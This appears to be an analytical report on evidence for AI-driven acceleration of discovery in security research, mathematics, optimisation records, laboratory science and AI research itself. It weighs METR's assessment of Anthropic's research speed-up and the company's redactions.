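AI probably caused much of the increase, though the credits alone don't prove it. Most of the additional reports for cURL and OpenSSL show some sign of AI involvement, but only 11% of the 2026 reports for Firefox and 1.3% of those for Microsoft do. But people who find flaws don't have to disclose how they found them, and Microsoft told customers to expect more security fixes because AI helps defenders find problems.

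Developers rated 2 of the 9 cURL flaws from 2025 above low severity, compared with 14 of the 36 from 2026. Across all the sources, however, severe flaws increased less than minor ones.

The number of flaws that attackers are known to use has grown much more slowly. The security company VulnCheck counted 10% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published vulnerabilities rose 45%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so this gap may close later. For now, the practical danger has grown less than the total number of discoveries.

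### Lists of open problems

Mathematical results vary so much in importance that counting them would mean little. Cunningham and Rush therefore used five lists of open problems that mathematicians had compiled before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. By mid-August, AI had helped solve two of these problems and half of another.

The best known is the Jacobian conjecture, from the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a map stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. Such a counterexample is easier to check than a long proof, because a checker only has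 to calculate the factor and find two points that the map sends to the same place. Cunningham and Rush count the problem as resolved but do not describe an independent check.

The other two come from a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In the next eight months, AI contributed to one full solution and one half-solution, and three mathematicians solved another problem. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in eight months would be about one in eight. Green's list alone is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, as Cunningham and Rush acknowledge. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry shows no acceleration.

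The collection of Erdős problems is much larger, and the rate of solutions seems to have clearly risen, but the dates are unreliable. Cunningham and Rush dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, although Bloom warns against using his list to measure how quickly people solve the problems. The rate also rose in 2024, before AI systems were known for solving such problems, and Cunningham and Rush cannot explain why.

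One Erdős problem is more informative than the count. In April 2026 Bloom published a list of the ten problems he considered most important, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture the following month, so the result could not have influenced Bloom's judgment of the problem's importance.

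### Optimisation records

Optimisation ought to suit AI well, since a computer can score every attempt. Cunningham and Rush nevertheless found no clear change of slope in any of seven series:

- In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set prediction error as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Training became about 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026. Five contributions credit AI, and they account for a fairly small share of the gain.
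- The CIFAR-10 contest times how long it takes to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one processor. An AI system built by the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but earlier contestants had made improvements just as large.
- Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Testers measure each version over 20,000 games against the same opponent. One change credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.
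- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025.
- MIPLIB, a public library of similar problems, received its largest waves of better solutions in 2019 and 2020.
- The Hutter Prize rewards programs that compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia. Nobody has beaten the record since October 2023.
- The last series tracks how the number of operations needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size. Mathematicians have lowered the best proven exponent by only 0.0024 since 2010, most recently in 2024.

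Some of these series provide little evidence about 2026. The latest Gurobi release in the data dates from 2025, too early to show any effect of the newest models. Progress in the nanoGPT contest resumed in September 2025 after an eight-month lull, and contestants may have used AI without saying so. Stockfish is better evidence because its developers publish changes continuously and test them all the same way.

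The flat series are surprising because AI has done well at optimisation elsewhere. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on all five problems they tried, using a simple model and very little compute. Cunningham and Rush expected such methods to have had a larger effect by August.

Part of the contrast with security may come from what each series counts. Every new flaw adds one to a vulnerability count, but a new optimisation method enters the record only if it beats all earlier ones. If attempts are independent and equally likely to be good, making ten times as many finds about ten times as many flaws, as long as plenty remain. The same increase adds only about 2.3 new optimisation records on average, the natural logarithm of 10. Real optimisers build on one another's methods, so they should do better than this, but a large rise in effort could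 still change the record only slightly.

### Four possible explanations

Cunningham and Rush suggest four reasons why AI may have accelerated some fields more than others.

1. People may have spent more on some fields. Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with its Mythos Preview model. Fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have increased spending on traditional methods.

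2. Some discoveries may be harder for language models, compared with how hard they are for people. The cause could be the problem itself, the cost of training on it, or how much training developers have devoted to it.

3. Some discoveries may stay secret. AI companies have good commercial reasons to hide better training methods, so the public record could miss the gains that matter most for AI development.

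4. Some series may be poor measures. If researchers fail to record many discoveries, or give them the wrong dates, a real acceleration will look flatter.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Poor data could hide an acceleration in mathematics, but not in Stockfish, because testers measure its strength precisely. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for training methods, but much less so for chess programs. Differences in spending fit both the surge in security and the flat record in chess, since few people have a reason to spend millions on Stockfish.

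Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If the main cause is spending, a company could speed up AI research by giving its agents more compute, but extra money would achieve less if the main cause is difficulty. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 may also have contributed, since they could have kept contestants in public competitions from using the model's full ability.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

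Cunningham and Rush listed six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open. Less than four weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased model proved that it can.

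The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force. The official problem allows such a force in the versions where the goal is to prove a breakdown, so a correct proof would settle the problem. It would still leave open whether a fluid with no external force can break down.

About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once and reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. People still made important choices. OpenAI staff selected the problems and assigned different versions to different groups of agents. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used another AI tool to combine useful ideas from the groups.

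OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that the two had solved a different problem, the version without viscosity but with an external force. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic who works with an Anthropic researcher later suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

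### What a computer check establishes

OpenAI published the proof as a paper and as Lean code. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an analysis of an earlier OpenAI release, explains that the Lean software confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem mathematicians care about.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a correct Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct, because the AI may have written a different proof. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty argument for a simple claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model's Lean proof compiled because it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which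 left the error in the original argument undetected.

They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is a weaker result, and its proof uses a different infinite sum. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

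Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the paper is right, but they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* also reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. The theorem therefore has strong support outside OpenAI, but the paper still needs ordinary expert review. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the $1 million prize, had not accepted the result when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

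### The October results

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from a test on about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a claimed result for about 9% of the problems. This figure is useful, even though OpenAI chose the problems, because it takes the model's failures into account.

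According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company told reporters that it had produced nearly every paper by giving one agent a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

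The release included Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Engadget wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but OpenAI says only that it consulted the group about how to publish them. Independent mathematicians had not verified the collection as a whole when it appeared, and experts have to read the results without Lean proofs to check that they are correct.

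OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly a computer can solve certain problems. The company published the model's output for both so that experts could examine it.

The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. This Millennium problem requires two proofs, one that the theory is mathematically sound and another that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims only the first. A committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, checked that the Lean code matched the problem and declared itself satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee published about a million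 lines of code, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the proof a very important milestone. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, which Witten thinks ten people of Balaban's ability would have completed by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the second part and guesses that a solution is far off. This suggests that an important strength of AI in mathematics has been persisting with known but laborious approaches.

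### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and AI researchers on his podcast, expects the same thing to happen to research on AI. In April 2025 he remarked that language models had not made a single new discovery. By November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His argument has five main steps:

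1. AI became good at mathematics very quickly. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium problem.
2. It did so because mathematical answers can be checked. Models have improved most at the parts of mathematics that depend on checking, such as finding counterexamples.
3. AI research can be checked too. A developer can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient or produces a better model.
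4. AI research depends less on the abilities that models still lack. Mathematicians want to understand why a result holds, while AI companies mainly want methods that work.
5. Many advances in AI come from combining existing ideas. Patel cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One researcher he knows believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredient, attention, was already in use.

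Patel concludes from these steps that AI will soon take over AI research. He then expects enough progress within one year for superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

The first step has strong support. The second is too simple, because the optimisation series are as easy to check as mathematics, yet most show no acceleration. The nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 contests are the most relevant, since both measure the kind of AI research Patel has in mind. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, concluded that people still have "at least a few nights of good sleep ahead" because the large effort on nanoGPT had produced small results.

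Patel can reply that these series end in August 2026, before OpenAI's new model solved Navier–Stokes. Progress in mathematics had also accelerated only moderately by then, and the largest results came over the next three months. The flat series are evidence against the claim that a reliable check is enough for rapid progress, but they don't show how the newest models would do. If those models become public and the nanoGPT record still improves at its old rate, Patel's argument will be much weaker.

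The third step also leaves out the time and computation needed to check ideas. A computer can verify a Lean proof with certainty and without running an experiment. To test a training method, a developer has to train a model, and the result contains random error and may not hold at a larger scale. If 10,000 agents each wanted to test an idea on 1,000 processors for a day, they would need 10 million processors to run the tests at the same time. With 100,000 processors, the tests would take 100 days. Small experiments use much less computation, but only some of their results carry over to large models.

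The transformer example also relies on hindsight. It is easy to see now which existing ideas fit together, but a researcher in 2015 would have had to choose among many combinations. Agents might be able to try far more of them, provided each test takes few resources.

### Questions as well as proofs

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI is automating proof but thinks people overestimate its significance. He compares it to computers taking over numerical calculation, which had once filled about half the working lives of eminent mathematicians, and later much of the work of rearranging formulas. Mathematicians moved on to other tasks each time. Ord expects them to do so again, because proof depends on asking good questions and creating new fields, and AI has shown little ability to do either.

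A machine could not make up for a lack of good questions by brute force. There are more possible statements that fit on one line of a journal page than particles in the observable universe. Even if a machine could prove each true statement in a microsecond, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance problem. Mathematicians must therefore have some way of finding good questions without considering most of the bad ones.

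Ord also measures a question's share of a discovery in bits, the units of information. If a theorem takes 500 bits to write down, the yes-or-no question behind it contains 499, and the answer adds one. A question can therefore contain most of a theorem's content, but finding the question isn't necessarily most of the work, because the answer's single bit can be extremely hard to obtain.

Ord considers new fields even more important. Probability theory gave mathematicians concepts such as independence and variance, which are needed to state the questions they answer. Its inventors needed no mathematics more advanced than the ancient Greeks had. Ord argues that there is little evidence on whether AI could ever do such work, partly because no good benchmark exists, and that the lack of a benchmark also makes the skill harder to train.

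The record of solved problems can't be used to answer this objection, because it covers the part of mathematics where success is easiest to recognise. *Math after AI* (2026) explains that mathematicians prize open problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to verify that work is both new and interesting.

Patel accepts Ord's description but argues that if AI could solve a Millennium problem without asking deep questions, it may not need to ask them to improve AI either. This reply is convincing for work with a fixed target, such as reducing the cost of training, but less so for research in which someone has to decide what to measure. In the shadow evaluations, people supplied the questions, and the agents still chose poor experiments and abandoned promising ideas too early. Patel's argument therefore gives reason to expect rapid automation of part of AI research, and the resulting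 progress depends on how large that part is.

### Laboratory sciences

The laboratory sciences lack a record comparable to those in mathematics or security. Cunningham and Rush note that peers usually judge physicists, chemists and biologists on the quality of their work, which no single number can measure. Most evidence about AI's contribution therefore comes from individual cases, in which the AI's work is often hard to separate from that of the people involved.

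In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group is right, the case shows that AI can help with an existing project but is poor evidence that AI can find a new biological system on its own.

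Counting papers can overstate AI's contribution to medicine, because many AI-assisted papers can appear without helping patients. Roberts and colleagues examined more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 and found that methodological flaws had kept all of them from producing a clinically useful tool. Those systems were older than today's language models, so the finding doesn't show what current agents can do.

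Physical experiments also limit how quickly discoveries can follow from better analysis. Suppose a project takes eight months of experiments and four months of reading, planning and analysis. Even if AI eliminated the four months, the project would be only 1.5 times as fast. AI could save more time by choosing better experiments, so that fewer are needed. Drugs take longer to develop. If Epoch AI is right that every drug approved by 2030 is already in development, a molecule that AI designs today will not affect the number of approvals until after 2030.

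### More papers without more progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI could even slow science down. In *Could AI slow science?*, they start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed.

Park and colleagues found that "disruptive" papers, which later researchers cite without citing the work that came before, make up a shrinking share of the total. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, they rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people and money were going into research by then. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that output per researcher had fallen in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine.

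Each measure has weaknesses. Changes in how scientists cite one another could explain part of the decline in disruptive papers, and the measure of disruption does not count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor find the evidence that progress per unit of effort is falling much clearer than the evidence that total progress has slowed. Output per researcher can fall while the overall pace stays steady, provided the number of researchers keeps growing.

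Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the growth in papers may be part of the problem. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when more are published, they pay more attention to work that is already famous and are more likely to miss new ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which encourages safe projects. If AI makes papers easier to write, it could worsen both problems. AI could also spread errors, since scientists often use software without testing it properly. Even before generative AI, machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, by their count. They add that AI could help find errors if journals and funders gave researchers reasons to use it that way.

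Until early 2026, data from arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers before peer review, showed little of the expected surge in papers. Brand (2026) examined the archive's records for the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000 papers in *Where is the acceleration of science?*. The number of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields had accelerated only slightly. Established researchers were listed on more papers than before, mainly because teams had grown. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was nearly flat.

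Brand also looked for signs that mathematicians were using AI to check their work. AI agents reviewed 4,800 proofs from the archive for errors. If mathematicians had run similar checks before posting, the errors that AI can detect should have become rarer. Instead, the error rate seemed to rise in 2025. AI reviewers make mistakes, but that should matter less for a comparison between years. Brand thinks the most likely explanation is that many researchers had not yet adopted the tools.

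The number of combinatorics papers posted to arXiv averaged 368 a month in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, according to Cunningham and Rush. They don't treat this increase as a measure of discovery. Important problems in the field were also resolved that year, including the unit distance conjecture, so there was some real progress, but the paper counts don't measure how much.

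At a Royal Society meeting in October, mathematicians complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers that people can hardly follow, Hindustan Times reports. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the companies' race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of the subject. Lean can do much of the work of checking whether a theorem is true, but someone still has to decide which theorems deserve attention and explain why they hold.

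Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the value of explanation with the Earth-centred model of the universe. Astronomers kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits until the model's predictions were very accurate. The Sun-centred model replaced it because it was simpler, although its predictions were initially no better. AI systems that only improve predictions could similarly keep a wrong theory in use for longer.

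This objection applies less to AI development than to most sciences. An AI company can profit from a faster training method without knowing why it works, and can test the method without waiting for other researchers to read a paper. If the company never publishes the method, the gain would not appear on arXiv or in METR's series.

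## Evidence from inside AI companies

Any speed-up in AI research should appear first in the records of the companies that do most of it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their internal figures, and Anthropic let METR examine many more. These figures describe real projects rather than tests, but each company chose what to measure and publish, and the results are hard to reconcile. At Anthropic, AI leads a quarter of the research, while at OpenAI it still needs help with some jobs that take a person a few minutes.

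### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's index sorts the company's AI research and development by Claude's role. Claude can collaborate with a person, lead the work while a person supervises, or complete it autonomously. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In an essay on the blog Noahpinion, Naam adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks, and that Anthropic recorded no tasks that Claude completed autonomously.

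Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A rater has to decide, for example, whether a person who set the goal and corrected two mistakes was supervising Claude or working alongside it. Most tasks fall into one of these two categories, so a slightly more generous rater could report a noticeably higher share. The rise since February is probably too large for rating errors alone to explain, but the exact figure of 26% deserves little weight.

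The share is also weak evidence about speed. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come mainly from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the February and August figures fit very different curves. If the share rises by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead half of the work by February 2027 and all of it a year later. On an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would pass half in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. Neither curve predicts when Claude will work without supervision,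 because the share of work it does autonomously has stayed at zero.

### Tasks with and without help at OpenAI

OpenAI's measure is closer to a time horizon. Its September report on research acceleration groups internal research tasks by how long a person would need for them, and gives the share that OpenAI's models completed with and without human help. On tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that, averaged over the first seven months of 2026, success fell to 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes.

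Test results suggest much longer horizons. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about three hours. Naam estimates horizons of four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, using the rule of thumb that links the ECI to time horizons. These estimates are 16 and 44 times his figure for OpenAI's own research.

The figure also barely changed over the seven months. Naam points out that July's results were similar to the average for the whole period. The middle of that period was about three months before July, so if the horizon had doubled every 89 days, July's figure should have been about twice the average.

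The 15 minutes is not directly comparable with METR's horizons, for several reasons. METR's agents work alone until they pass or fail, whereas a researcher at OpenAI can step in at any time. Sometimes researchers step in because they are impatient or have a preference that the original request left out. A model that would have succeeded alone is then recorded as needing help.

OpenAI's task lengths may also describe its own staff, who know the code and so work faster than METR's testers, who are new to a project. If the difference is tenfold, which is Naam's upper estimate, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes would take one of METR's testers two and a half hours, and most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol would disappear.

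Researchers also choose which tasks to give a model. As models improve, they may assign harder tasks that take the same amount of time, which would keep the success rate flat even as ability rose. METR avoids this problem by giving each model the same tasks.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as a missing permission or an unclear request. Suppose such problems spoil 10% of tasks. A model would then need to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If its success rate fell as gradually with task length as it does on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, this alone would cut the 80% horizon to less than a third of its original length.

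Naam accepts that the comparison is not like for like, but thinks the difference is far too large to ignore. His figure is a useful description of how often OpenAI's researchers have to step in. If the model completed each short task without help 86% of the time, it would complete a project of 20 such tasks in a row without help only 5% of the time. The figure is a much less reliable measure of how quickly the models are improving, because the tasks and the researchers' habits may have changed along with the models.

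### Lines of code and staff polls

Anthropic's other figures suggest much larger gains. Anthropic says the amount of code its engineers merge each day was steady until 2024, rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work autonomously for longer. The company calls the resulting eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

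Kwa tried to convert the code into research, on the assumption that today's lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. A simple economic model shows how such a conversion works:

U = G^a

Here U is the uplift, G is the growth in code output, and a is the share of a researcher's time previously spent coding. If G is 8, the uplift is 2 if coding took a third of the time and 2.8 if it took half. The model assumes that researchers can partly substitute code for other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about each.

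A reader of Kwa's note objected that the result changes if every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If coding took half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would only double the research they could finish, and so only double the code they needed. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that most of the new code adds nothing. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also reject his modelling assumptions. The code counts are therefore compatible with an uplift of two, but they can't establish it.

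Anthropic's employees report even larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to the Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

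Even an accurate answer of 12 could correspond to a much smaller overall speedup. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. People also tend to overestimate their own gains, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. The increase since Mythos 5 may be more informative than the level, if the same kinds of people answered both polls and overestimated by the same factor.

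### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, aimed to measure the speed of progress. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration.

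*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended on test scores supplied by the company. In a few cases Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

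Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is mainly that the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

Accounts of the assessment quote different ranges of uncertainty because METR gave several, and they measure different things:

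| Estimate | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgement about progress on well-specified tasks |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for the growth of the AECI |
| No single estimate | 1.1 to 2.9 | results from different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | not reported | the benchmark analysis with other developers' models included |

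*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, whereas METR says only that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to either number. The 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is a statistical result, but it assumes one way of analysing the scores. The range Lorica reports, from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, shows how much that choice matters.

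The drop to 1.4 suggests that the industry as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has, and that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors, as Naam argues for its public models. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a company can learn from what others have released.

### Compute, people and AI

A company could improve its models faster by increasing its training compute faster. METR examined Anthropic's compute data and is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. Compute still grew and contributed to progress, but if it grows at a steady rate, it should add about the same amount of progress each year, so it can't explain why progress sped up.

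The rest of the company's research must then have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Let c be the share of earlier progress that came from growth in compute. If compute adds as much each year as it did before, everything else has to contribute m times as much:

m = (1.9 − c) / (1 − c)

The value of m is 2.8 if compute accounted for half of the earlier progress, and 2.3 if it accounted for 30%. METR had therefore thought a large acceleration unlikely. Each improvement in methods tends to be harder to find than the last, so the company would have needed a remarkable increase in some other input, such as research labour.

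METR tentatively estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of that acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.2.

The 80% figure is harder to support than the acceleration. METR can see when AI use rose and when progress sped up, but it cannot observe how Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace. But other things changed too, and METR lists Anthropic's non-AI sources of research progress among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic attributed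 the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, which fits that view.

Several people who follow the subject closely had expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the reviewers found an acceleration because they expected one.

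METR also found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would become a serious bottleneck to this acceleration in the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its present assessment. The finding is therefore much weaker than a forecast that progress will keep accelerating. A year is also a short period, and some bottlenecks may appear only after research speeds up.

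### How unreleased models change the trend

People outside Anthropic can measure only the models it releases. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found that they had gained 13.6 points a year on its index. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released later, was only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the normal error. Whether progress had jumped or continued as before therefore depended on which model was measured.

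METR could add models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR used these codenames in place of Anthropic's internal ones. Including the newest models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times.

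Released models can stay on the old trend even while a company's best internal models improve much faster. Suppose the internal models gain 14 points a year until October 2025, then 1.9 times as much, or 26.6 points, over the next year. During that year, the delay between training a model and releasing it grows from one month to six. The released models would then gain only about 14.5 points over the year, almost exactly the old rate.

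If the company always waited six months to release each model, the public would see the same acceleration six months late. To hide an acceleration for a whole year, the company would have to keep lengthening the delay or release weaker versions of its best models. When METR published its assessment in November, Anthropic had held Model 2 back for about four months.

Adding internal models can also make progress appear to accelerate when it has not. Suppose old models are dated by their release and new ones by the end of training, which usually comes three months earlier. Over a single year, this difference in dating would make steady progress look 25% faster. METR also had few unreleased models, so an unusually strong one could change the slope considerably.

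The steady rise of the public ECI is therefore weaker evidence against a recent acceleration than it seems. The gap between internal and public models also affects forecasts based on METR's time horizons. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so the feedback from AI to AI research depends on the company's best internal model, but almost all published tests measure the best public model.

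### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and several important findings did. The public version includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss.

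The redactions covered the detailed description of METR's data, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to KSL, they also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than it should on a question this important.

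Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining the speed-up in detail would help other developers go faster too, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He adds that the information is commercially sensitive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had financial reasons to care about how outsiders saw its progress.

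McCandlish's argument is reasonable for some of the evidence, since a list of successful training methods would clearly help competitors. It is harder to judge whether less specific information, such as how much of the progress came from each broad cause, would help them nearly as much. That information would let outsiders check the 80% estimate.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* interprets the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, since METR based its conclusions on all the evidence, including what was redacted. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Readers can therefore give METR's judgement some extra weight because it saw the redacted evidence, but they can't tell how much.

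### Anthropic's own estimates and METR's reviews

Anthropic had already published lower figures, both short of a doubling. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Both are consistent with METR's estimate of 1.9, because they lie within its confidence interval and METR had data on newer models. Given the uncertainty, the difference between 1.5 and 1.9 is too small to show that the speed-up grew between September and November.

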